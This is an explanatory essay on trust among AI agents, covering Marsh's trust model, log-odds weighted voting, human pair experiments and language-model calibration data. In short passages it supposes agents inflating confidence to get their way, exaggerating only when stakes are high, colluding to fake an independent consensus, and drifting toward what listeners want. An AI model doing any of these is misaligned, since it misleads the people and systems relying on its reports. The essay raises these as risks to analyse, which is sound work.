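# Trust among AI agents: can it arise from their own confidence signals, or must an authority assign it?

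## What would it mean for trust among AI agents to emerge rather than be assigned?

Trust among AI agents is one agent's reliance on another when both work on the same task. An agent is an AI system, usually a language model with access to tools, that takes steps towards a goal by itself. Several agents that exchange messages or share a workspace make up a multi-agent system. Trust is assigned when the people who build the system decide beforehand which agents the others should rely on. They can do this by appointing a coordinator (an agent or program that hands out the work and checks or combines the results), fixing each agent's role, or issuing credentials. Emergent trust develops instead from the agents' own signals and interactions.

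Suppose three agents review a proposed software change. Two approve it, but the third objects, putting the probability that the change opens a security hole at 95%. No agent outranks the others, and there is no coordinator to settle the disagreement.

The word "trust" covers two questions here. One is whether the approving agents should now believe the objector. This is a question of epistemic trust, the willingness to believe what an agent says. The other is whether the change goes in and who may decide that, which is a question of authority, the right to decide or act for others. Answering one doesn't settle the other. All three agents may come to agree that the hole is real and still have no right to stop the release, because the company that owns the software has kept that right for one of its engineers. An agent with the right to block can also be wrong about the code. The company is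 the agents' principal, the party on whose behalf they act, and authority over the software starts with it. A principal could decree that the most confident reviewer wins, but confidence would then carry authority only because the principal had granted it.

Anthropic's announcement *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a working system close to this case. A team of agents looks for bugs in parallel, filters out false alarms, and ranks the remaining findings. A human still decides whether to approve the change. The company reports that the share of its own software changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, though this figure doesn't measure how many of the comments were right. A companion guide, Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, explains that by default the agents' findings neither approve nor block a change, and a designated owner of the code must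 sign off. But an engineer can write a rule that holds up a change based on the number of severe findings, in which case the agents' judgement has authority because a person with the standing to grant it did so.

Chandrasekharan (2002), a cognitive scientist writing about software agents well before language models, divided trust slightly differently, into three kinds. Trust for security concerns whether to let another agent into one's system. Trust for learning concerns whether the other agent's beliefs are true, justified and relevant. Trust for delegation concerns whether the other agent can do a job and will do it. Trust for learning is almost exactly epistemic trust, and trust for security is mostly a matter of authority. Trust for delegation mixes the two, which is perhaps why discussions of agents that hand work to one another so often switch between them.

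The room for emergent trust depends on how the agents are arranged. Independent agents work on the same task without contact, and a program combines their answers at the end. Under a coordinator, workers receive subtasks and report back, and the coordinator decides what to keep. Peers message one another directly, so each has to judge what the others tell it. Mixtures of these arrangements are common. In one old scheme, a component broadcasts a request for someone to do a job, agents that can do it reply with bids, and the component agrees on a contract with a bidder. The procedure is fixed in advance, but the choice of worker depends on the bids. Finding out which arrangement performs best requires testing them.

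### What an agent can offer about itself

An internal signal is information that an agent produces about its own state. The simplest is stated confidence, such as when an agent writes that it is 95% sure or "almost certain". This takes no effort to produce, and any recipient can read it.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability it gave to the answer it wrote can serve as a measure of confidence. But that probability applies to one particular wording. If the model could have expressed the same claim in five ways, each wording may have a low probability even though their combined probability is high.

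Agreement among repeated answers avoids that difficulty. Someone asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how often it gives the same answer, even if the wording differs. Eight out of ten suggests more confidence than four out of ten. A model can still be consistently wrong, and every repetition takes computing time.

Researchers can also train a small classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. The classifier learns from questions with known answers to predict whether a new answer is right. A peer that receives only the model's messages cannot do this because it cannot see the activations. Everyone else also has to trust whoever trains the classifier, so trust based on this signal is still assigned to a small degree.

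The last signal is the clarity of the message, which has no agreed measure. Here it means how specific, consistent and checkable the message is. For example, "This looks insecure" is unclear, while "Line 214 accepts a file path from the user without checking it, so a user can read files outside the project folder" is clear. A fluent model can easily write a clear message that is wrong, so clarity alone is weak evidence of truth. It is mainly useful for helping the other reviewers see what to test.

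External evidence, such as test results, outcomes, track records and credentials, does not depend on what an agent reports about itself when asked. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that institutions partly confer trustworthiness on an agent, much as peer review and penalties for dishonesty support the credibility of human experts. They propose cryptographically secure credentials that record details such as an agent's developer, model version and main training data, together with checks that the agent has permission for a given action. When two trustworthy agents contradict each other, they suggest that a third "verifier" agent examine both agents' logs and adjudicate, with its own reasoning also logged. That would settle the disputed software change, but somebody would have to decide which agent is the verifier.

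External evidence is much sturdier than internal signals, but it can miss what matters in a particular case. Chandrasekharan gives the example of a passenger who has ridden safely with the same taxi driver many times and one evening sees the driver come out of a bar, showing no sign of drink. Most people would hesitate to get in, despite the spotless record, because it describes the average trip and the passenger needs to know about tonight. An agent's confidence in a particular answer is also information about the case at hand, and it is often available before a test exists or anyone has seen the outcome, though it may not be reliable.

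### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence can be judged by its calibration and its discrimination, which are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. In this invented example, two agents give the same ten answers, six of them correct, but with different confidence.

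| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 99% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated because it claims 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Agent B is badly overconfident, claiming about 95% on average with the same six correct answers out of ten, yet it tends to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. If one correct and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half, is 79% for Agent B and 50% for Agent A. A person with time to recheck four answers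 could choose the four that Agent B gave 90% and catch three of its four errors. With Agent A, they would have to choose at random and would catch 1.6 errors on average.

Agent B's fault is easier to correct. A listener who has seen enough of its answers can learn that its "99%" means about 83% and its "90%" means 25%, though in practice this would take far more than ten answers. This doesn't help with Agent A, whose stated confidence never varies. Correcting Agent B's numbers also requires a record of its past answers, which a listener meeting both agents for the first time doesn't have. A listener who takes the numbers at face value will side with Agent B whenever the two disagree on a new question, even when Agent B claims 90%, the level at which it has been wrong three times out of four. In the software review, then, the objector's 95% means little until the others know how often it has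 been right at that level, or whether it attaches 95% to everything.

### From Marsh to language models

The question goes back to *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling (Marsh, 1994). Marsh objected that designers of multi-agent systems assumed their agents were trustworthy. He argued that this assumption worked in the laboratory but would fail outside it, where some agents would be malicious. He proposed giving each agent a numerical notion of trust that it could compute and revise.

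He distinguished an agent's basic trust, which is its general disposition after all its experience, from its general trust in one particular other agent and from its situational trust in that agent for a particular job. Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but certainly not to fly the plane. The values run from −1, complete distrust, up to but never reaching +1. Marsh left out +1 because blind trust involves no weighing of evidence and so, on his account, is not trust at all. For an agent x considering an agent y in a situation α, the central formula is

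T<sub>x</sub>(y, α) = U<sub>x</sub>(α) × I<sub>x</sub>(α) × T̂<sub>x</sub>(y)

where U is what x stands to gain, I is how important the situation is to x, and T̂ is x's estimate of its general trust in y, drawn from remembered dealings in similar situations. An optimistic agent takes the highest remembered value as its estimate, a pessimistic one the lowest, and a realistic one the mean. Agent x then cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold:

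threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence of y + T̂<sub>x</sub>(y)) × I<sub>x</sub>(α)

To apply this to the brother with invented numbers, let the gain be 0.8, the importance 0.5 and the general trust 0.6 for both journeys, which makes situational trust 0.24 in each. For the drive, with a risk of 0.3 and a competence of 0.7, the threshold is about 0.12, so Marsh accepts. For the flight, with a risk of 0.9 and a competence of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.69, so he refuses. Marsh himself noted that the formula has oddities. For example, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, an agent that x distrusts comes out as trusted in a situation where x expects to lose.

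Trust in this model is emergent in one respect, because no authority tells x what to think of y. But the model leaves out y's own confidence. Chandrasekharan objected in 2002 that Marsh treats the trusted party as passive, when in real life that party constantly sends out signals and trust depends much on communication. The criticism is fair, though Marsh's opening example does include such signals. A stranded motorist accepts help from a stranger who wears garage overalls and drives a pick-up truck, but would question the same man at length if he wore jeans and drove an old Volkswagen. Signals like these can be faked, since anyone can buy overalls.

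Later work put more weight on records that agents could share. The seminal papers listed in PosoMAS's *Bibliography for Trust and Reputation in Multi-Agent Systems* include one by Schillo and colleagues (2000) on using trust to detect deceitful agents and one by Mui and colleagues (2002) on a computational model of trust and reputation. Reputation adds the testimony of third parties to an agent's own experience. This testimony is more plentiful than experience but easier for dishonest agents to manipulate.

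Many earlier systems exchanged bids and requests in fixed formats. Language-model agents write prose, which carries hedges, reasons and degrees of certainty even if no one designed a field for them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), accordingly treats role-based and emergent interaction as distinct ways for such agents to work together. Researchers have also returned to the older problem of trust. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a pilot study, draws on Marsh and his contemporaries. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) divides the trustworthiness of communication between agents into six dimensions, but allows that other factors may also matter.

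### Three conditions

Trust can emerge from the agents' own confidence signals only if those signals help predict whether the agents are right. If the objecting reviewer is right no more often when it reports 95% confidence than when it reports 60%, the approvers gain nothing by considering the number, even if the reviewer reports it honestly.

The signals must also be hard to fake. If claiming more confidence gives an agent more influence, an agent whose goal is to get its way does better by always claiming 99% confidence. One party could also run ten agents that all do this. Marchal and colleagues warn of a related danger, that agents could collude to produce seemingly independent sources and so create a false consensus. Approvals should therefore be counted separately only if the agents reached them independently.

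Finally, listeners must use the signals properly, heeding well-founded objections without giving in to merely emphatic ones. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) describes a method in which an agent first summarises from past interactions which of its peers are reliable, then uses that summary when it answers. When the researchers made the history misleading, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. They rightly take the fall as confirmation that the agent acts on the trust it has formed, but it also means that a capable model gave up about half of its correct answers because it relied on the wrong peers.

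## When does weighting votes by confidence make a group more accurate?

If the three agents reviewing the software change take a simple majority vote, the two approvers win. The classic defence of majority voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It applies to voters who err independently and who all have the same chance, above one half, of being right. A majority of such voters is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a group of three and 71.0% in a group of seven (Shapley and Grofman, 1984, *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*). If each voter's chance is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

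Most groups mix strong and weak judges, so giving everyone an equal vote wastes information. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) show in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* that a weighted vote is the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in their ability to judge how to reach it, such as the heads of production, marketing and personnel who together manage a firm. Lloyd Shapley proved the same result independently, then learned that researchers in pattern recognition had known the mathematics since the 1960s.

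### The weights and where they come from

Each voter's weight is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the voter is right and ln is the natural logarithm. The group adds up the weights on each side and goes with the heavier side. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side.

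This follows from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence changes the odds of a claim. Suppose the odds of yes start at 1 to 1, and a voter who is right 90% of the time votes yes. That vote has a probability of 0.9 if yes is correct and 0.1 if no is correct, so it multiplies the odds of yes by 9. A no from a voter who is right 60% of the time divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Because the voters err independently, each vote changes the odds by the same factor regardless of the other votes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the final odds favour yes exactly when the yes weights add up to more than the no weights. No rule using the same votes can be right more often than one that always picks the likelier answer.

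Three independent voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 are right 79.2% of the time by simple majority, which is worse than the best voter alone. If each vote is weighted by the log-odds of the voter's accuracy, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker voters have a combined weight of only 0.81, so the strongest voter decides every outcome, though nobody appointed it, and the group is right 90% of the time.

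In a group of three, the best voter should decide alone only if its odds of being right exceed the product of the other two voters' odds. Two 60% voters have odds of 1.5 each, which multiply to 2.25, so the best voter has to be right more than 69% of the time to outweigh both. Shapley and Grofman show that a small change in one voter's accuracy can change the best rule. In a group with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best voter should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority, which is right 71.9% of the time. In a group of five with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the best member alone is right 90.0% of the time, a simple majority 87.7% and the weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote lets the two strong voters decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

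A voter's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so a group can assign it before knowing who else will vote. But the voter's power also depends on who else votes, so the same agent might decide every result in one group and never affect the result in another.

### From average accuracy to confidence

In the original theorem, p is a voter's general competence, which a group might estimate from a track record. But the derivation also works if p varies from question to question, in which case a voter's confidence in each answer could serve as the estimate.

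Consider two agents that are each right 90% of the time on half of their questions and 60% of the time on the other half. Each knows which kind of question it is facing, and the questions one agent is good at are no more or less likely to be ones the other is good at. Both average 75%, so a group that relies only on their track records has no reason to prefer either and is right 75% of the time. If the group takes the more confident answer on each question, it is right 82.5% of the time. The whole gain comes from the questions on which one agent is confident and the other isn't.

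In the software review, the objector puts the probability of a security hole at 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1. If the two approvers are each 80% sure that there is no hole, their combined odds against one are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1. The objector's odds are higher, so the group should put the probability of a hole at 54%. If the approvers were each 82% sure, their combined odds would be higher than the objector's, and the group should think a hole less likely than not.

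These sums assume that a hole was as likely as not before anyone looked. If it wasn't, adding up the agents' confidence counts the starting odds once for every agent. Suppose that one change in twenty has a hole, and that three agents with independent evidence each conclude that the chance is now 50%. Their weights are all zero, so adding them leaves the group undecided. But each agent found evidence that raised the odds of a hole from 1 to 19 to even, a factor of 19. Multiplying the starting odds by 19 three times gives 361 to 1, or a 99.7% chance. Agents that share only their final confidence therefore also need to agree on the starting odds.

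### One inflated claim

Now let one of the two 60% voters in the first example claim to be right 99% of the time. Its weight rises to 4.60, more than the other two voters' 2.60 combined. It decides every question, and the group's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Smaller exaggerations do less harm, as the same arithmetic shows:

| Accuracy claimed by one 60% voter | Who decides | Group's accuracy |
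|---|---|---|
| 60% to 85% | the strongest voter | 90.0% |
| 86% to 93% | any two who agree | 79.2% |
| 94% or more | the voter making the claim | 60.0% |

The rule thus tolerates a fair amount of error in the weights, but near the top of the scale a few percentage points make a large difference. Underreporting confidence can also lower accuracy. If the strongest voter reports 65% instead of 90%, the group returns to a simple majority vote, which is right 79.2% of the time.

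### Six voters or one voter six times

Enough weak voters can outweigh one 90% voter. Six 60% voters have a combined weight of 2.43 against the strong voter's 2.20, so they should overrule the strong voter if all six oppose it. This happens on fewer than one question in a hundred, and the six are right in only 56% of those cases. Adding them therefore raises the group's accuracy only from 90.0% to 90.1%.

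Suppose instead that the six are copies that always give the same answer. The rule then lets them outvote the strong voter whenever they disagree with it, although the strong voter is right in six out of seven of those cases. The copies together have only one voter's worth of evidence, but the rule treats them as independent. The group's accuracy drops to 60%, thirty percentage points lower than if it had followed the strong voter alone. If the six had been independent, the rule would have raised accuracy above the strong voter's by a tenth of a percentage point.

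Even occasional copying can change the correct decision. Suppose the six voters are independent on 99 questions out of 100 and all give the same copied answer on the remaining one. Independent 60% voters are seldom all wrong together, so that one question in a hundred accounts for about half of their unanimous mistakes. Their unanimous opposition should now multiply the odds by 6.5 instead of 11.4, which is no longer enough to overrule the strong voter's factor of 9. The original margin was thin, and a larger or more accurate group could withstand more copying.

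Shapley and Grofman address this by sorting voters into blocs whose members may err together but whose errors are independent of those in other blocs. The group finds the best voting rule within each bloc, calculates how often the bloc is right, and gives it a single log-odds weight. The six copies form a bloc that is right 60% of the time and gets a weight of 0.41, so the strong voter again outweighs them.

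For partial overlap, a formula in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives the number of independent experts that would be as informative as J correlated ones:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It concerns experts who estimate a quantity, so it is only a rough guide to votes. Six experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of experts at that correlation is worth more than two.

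Errors can also be linked so that unanimous agreement indicates a wrong answer. Shapley and Grofman imagine an opponent who can deceive or bribe only one of three voters, without the group knowing which. That voter is always wrong, while the other two are independently right, say, 90% of the time. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. A majority vote is right 81% of the time, but a group that follows the majority when the vote is split and reverses unanimous votes is right 82% of the time. No set of weights can produce that rule, because under weighted voting extra support never counts against an answer.

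People make some allowance for whether opinions were formed independently. *Majority rules*, a review of how people combine opinions, describes an experiment in which participants gave more weight to informants who hadn't seen one another's opinions than to informants who had. In another experiment, participants discounted an informant who had seen someone else's opinion, but only when they were motivated to disregard what the informants thought.

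### Pairs who share their confidence

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people can combine their judgements in roughly this way. Two people viewed two displays of six striped patches, each display lasting 85 milliseconds. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose which display it was. They then shared their choices and, if they disagreed, talked until they reached a joint decision. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity as the slope of the curve relating the person's choices to the contrast difference, with a steeper slope indicating a better observer.

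They compared four accounts of what a pair might do. The partners might share only their choices and settle disagreements by the equivalent of a coin flip. They might learn from feedback which of them is better and follow that person. They might share how confident they are each time. Or they might share everything, both what they saw and how reliable their view of it was. For pairs that share confidence, the predicted sensitivity is at most

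s<sub>pair</sub> = (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>) / √2

In this model, a person's confidence is the contrast they perceived divided by the noise in their own vision, and the pair adds the two ratios. The division gives each ratio the same amount of noise, one unit. Two independent units of noise add up to √2 units, while the signals add in full, which gives the formula. The pair does better than its better member only if

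s<sub>min</sub> / s<sub>max</sub> > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

Two equally sensitive partners should be 41% more sensitive together than either is alone. With a partner half as sensitive, the better observer gains only 6%, and with a partner a quarter as sensitive, the pair is 12% less sensitive than the better observer alone.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs of similar ability were significantly more sensitive than their better members. Flipping a coin or following the better partner can't produce that result, so both explanations were ruled out. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one or both partners' displays. The 11 pairs still outperformed their better members when both partners had the same amount of noise, but not reliably when only one had it. In most cases where the weaker partner's sensitivity was less than 0.4 times the stronger's, the pair did worse than its better member.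 The confidence-sharing model predicts this loss, while the model in which partners share everything predicts that it never happens.

Two more experiments separated talking from feedback. In one, fourteen pairs were told the right answer after every trial but could share only their choices, and they did no better than their better members. In the other, eleven pairs could talk but were never told the right answer, and they did outperform their better members. So pairs in this task could benefit from working together without a record of past results, but only if they could communicate their confidence. This is good evidence that trust can emerge from confidence signals, though the groups were small, the task was simple, and both partners had every reason to be honest. Bahrami and colleagues note that the pairs could have shared more than confidence and used the extra information poorly, though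 the researchers never observed a pair explicitly doing so.

A weak partner can do harm, even though the log-odds rule gives a weak voter only a small weight, because the confidence that partners share doesn't show how clearly each of them saw. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* uses the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether the bowler's foot crossed the line. One umpire may have perceived a larger gap while the other had a clearer view. Confidence combines the size of the gap and the clarity of the view into a single number, so neither umpire can tell how much of the other's confidence comes from a clear view. In the model, a person who sees almost nothing still produces confidence values of ordinary size, made up almost entirely of noise. A calibrated observer in that position would report 50% every time and have no weight. According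 to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, the loss from a weaker partner disappeared when the experimenters supplied a scale for reporting confidence, which suggests that much of the problem was in how the partners expressed their confidence.

### When the confident answer is the popular mistake

The benefit doesn't depend on conversation. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had people do a version of the same visual task alone and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. He then matched 38 of them by score into 19 "virtual" pairs and, on each trial, took the more confident member's answer. These answers were right 69.88% of the time, against 67.82% for the better member of each pair, and they beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person raised the figure to 71.88%.

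Koriat had first adjusted the ratings so that everyone had the same average confidence and the same spread, to remove differences in how confident people usually are. The pattern also held with the unadjusted ratings in this experiment, so the adjustment doesn't explain the result. However, the participants were similar in ability, which is also the favourable case in Bahrami and colleagues' model.

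Koriat then used questions that most people get wrong. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and he had deliberately included pairs that mislead the eye. Across the 39 virtual pairs, the results depended on whether the majority was right:

| Whose answer | Questions most people get right | Questions most people get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident member, trial by trial | 85.87% | 19.87% |
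| Better member of the pair | 82.48% | 26.60% |

On the misleading questions, the more confident answers were less accurate than even those of the pair's weaker member, who scored 25.16%. Taking the less confident answer each time would have been the best policy, with 31.89% correct. General-knowledge questions showed the same pattern. For example, when two people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

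Koriat proposes that people answer by sampling from a store of cues and impressions that they largely share with others, and that their confidence reflects how consistently the sampled cues point to one answer. If most of the shared cues favour Sydney as Australia's capital, people who choose Sydney will tend to find that their cues agree and feel sure, while those who choose Canberra will have a more mixed sample. Confidence therefore rises with an answer's popularity, even when nobody knows what the others chose. It predicts accuracy as long as the popular answer is usually correct.

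A group could look well calibrated over a representative set of questions and still be most confident in its wrong answers on a particular subset, which makes the problem harder to fix than one person's overconfidence. Koriat points out that following confidence would still be sensible on average for someone who cannot tell which questions belong to that subset. When the results came out, Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist then at Basel, asked in The Psychologist whether anyone can learn to recognise the misleading questions in advance.

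Choosing the more confident of two answers helps more when the answers are independent. In a further experiment, participants did the line and shape tasks twice, a week apart, and Koriat took the answer that each person had given with more confidence. On questions that most people get right, the more confident answers beat the less confident ones by 2.68 percentage points, compared with 6.62 points when the two answers came from different people. One person's two answers were also much less independent, with a correlation of 0.63, against 0.02 between the members of a pair.

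### People give their partners too equal a say

Listeners may not weight confidence and ability properly, even when information about both is available. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) measured how much weight people in Denmark, Iran and China gave a partner's opinion relative to their own, then compared it with the best weighting. People weighted the two opinions nearly equally, whatever the difference in ability.

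Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes a study of 98 men working in pairs. In each of 256 trials, both partners reported which of two displays contained a faint target and how confident they were. When they disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, made the final decision. The better partners were right about 70% of the time and so should have deferred about 30% of the time, but they deferred more than 40% of the time. The weaker partners should have deferred about 70% of the time but did so only about half the time.

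The 30% benchmark assumes that the better partner can use confidence to defer in just those disagreements where the other partner is right. Without that information, someone who is right in 70% of disagreements should never defer, because deferring at random 30% of the time lowers the score from 70% to 58%. The measured bias is therefore a failure to use information about ability, and the frequency of deferring is only a rough sign of it.

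The bias persisted when the researchers showed participants a running record of each partner's performance, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when they paid for correct decisions. Bahrami, the senior author, suggests that people may be reluctant to take sole responsibility or to exclude a partner. Language models may not behave similarly, since these social motives needn't apply to them.

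Partners also tend to adjust their confidence to match each other's. This can help, because the same words or numbers often mean different things to different people. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites a study in which pairs gradually came to use the same language for confidence, and pairs whose language matched more closely gained more accuracy. But *Making better decisions in groups* warns that matching the confidence partners express hides any difference in their ability.

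### Which assumptions carry the result

A common confidence scale matters more than perfect calibration. Suppose every agent exaggerates by doubling its log odds, so that a true 60% becomes 69% and a true 90% becomes 99%. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the group still makes the same decisions, because all the weights double together, but it is too confident in them. Exaggeration can make the decisions worse when agents exaggerate by different amounts, as when one 60% voter claims 99% and the others report their true figures.

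The rule also depends on honest reports. The group loses the same thirty percentage points whether an agent lies about its confidence or is sincerely mistaken. A track record can expose an agent that consistently exaggerates, but one that exaggerates only when the stakes are high could keep a good record.

Votes must also be independent, which neither calibration nor honesty can ensure. Each of the six copies can truthfully report that it is 60% sure, be right exactly 60% of the time, and still help bring the group's accuracy down from 90% to 60%. A single round of votes and confidence reports can't show whether six agreeing voters are copies or independent. Whoever adds up the votes needs to know where the answers came from, such as whether several agents run on the same model or read the same source.

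## How well do a language model's confidence and clarity track whether it is right?

The log-odds rule needs a probability from every voter. There are four common ways to get one from a language model, but not all of them are available when the agent comes from another company.

### Getting a confidence signal out of a model

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had each model end its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) asked three times and averaged the scores. This takes only a few extra words, and any company's agent can do it. But the model generates the score as text, just as it does the answer, so the score varies with the wording of the request and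 can drift towards what the listener seems to want. Models also tend to give high, round numbers, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which combines a survey of 120 papers with new experiments.

A program can instead read the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Lin and Hooi multiply the probabilities of the n tokens in the final answer and take the nth root, so that long answers don't look doubtful just because they are long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36, and the square root gives a confidence of 60%. This method needs no extra runs of the model, but it works only if the provider releases the probabilities, and commercial providers often don't. It also fails with models that reason before answering. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*,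 found that such a model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, which raises the probabilities of the answer's tokens even when the answer is wrong.

Measuring agreement among repeated answers requires one model run per answer. A second model can group answers that imply each other, so that different wordings of the same answer aren't counted as different answers. Anyone who can question another company's agent can do this without that company's help. Agreement between actions is harder to measure. Two different database queries may return the same result, and the same query may return different results an hour later, so someone has to decide for each task which actions count as equivalent.

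Once trained, a probe on the model's internal activations adds almost no computation to each answer, but only someone with access to those activations can run it. It may also learn patterns specific to its training questions. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict if an agent's tool calls are right.

When agents belong to different companies, the listener receives a probe reading or a token probability as a number in a message, just like a stated confidence, and can't see how the sender produced it. Repeated sampling is the exception, because the listener can do the sampling itself.

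### Single questions

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when prompted suitably. They also found that tuning a raw model into an assistant could make its self-assessments less reliable. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues studied models without access to their internals and found that stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

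Newer models are still overconfident, but how much depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

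To vary difficulty alone, the researchers gave models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also stated the chance that their guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers took the true probabilities from actuarial tables. For the one-year range, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, when the true chance was 9.6%. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to difficulty, so it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones. A listener who learned from routine software changes how much an agent usually exaggerates would therefore correct too little on a difficult change.

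Models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated on this test than ordinary chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some were nearly impossible to answer without looking them up, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,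 scored 0.367.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. The one human volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet had almost the same Brier score, 0.105. The volunteer must therefore have been better at knowing which answers to doubt.

A group also needs its members to use the same confidence scale, and current models don't. In a chart-reading quiz, Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, recorded the following averages over 102 answers per model:

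| Model | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

If a group weighted votes by these average confidences, the log-odds rule would give Gemini's vote 1.8 times the weight of Fable's. If it used their accuracies instead, Gemini's vote would get about half the weight of Fable's. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, though.

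### Long tasks

An agent that searches documents or repairs software may take dozens of steps. If every step had a 95% chance of success and the steps were independent, the first twenty would all succeed only 36% of the time. But steps are seldom independent. Lin and colleagues show why this matters with two steps that each succeed half the time. If both succeed when the same coin lands heads, the whole task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. In both cases, a stated confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, but multiplying the two gives the wrong chance of success for the whole task, 25%.

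In ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores, one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed the first twenty steps without a mistake in 62% of runs. Multiplying the success rates of those steps gave a prediction of only 49%, which was too low because mistakes clustered in the same runs.

An agent can avoid the multiplication by forecasting the success of the whole task. Lin and colleagues asked for this forecast at every step and compared it with the success rate of the runs that reached that step. They used ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, and 300 questions from HotpotQA, with a limit of six. HotpotQA questions require an agent to combine facts from several articles.

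| Model and task | Tasks completed | Forecast minus success rate, early steps | Forecast minus success rate, late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30 points | +83 points |

All four became more overconfident as their runs went on. Runs that go well tend to finish early, so those still going are mostly failing. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the HotpotQA runs that ended after three steps but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit, and its forecasts didn't fall to match. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen on the same questions but was worse calibrated, so the link between capability and calibration that Xiong and colleagues saw in single answers may not hold here.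 Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 forecasts.

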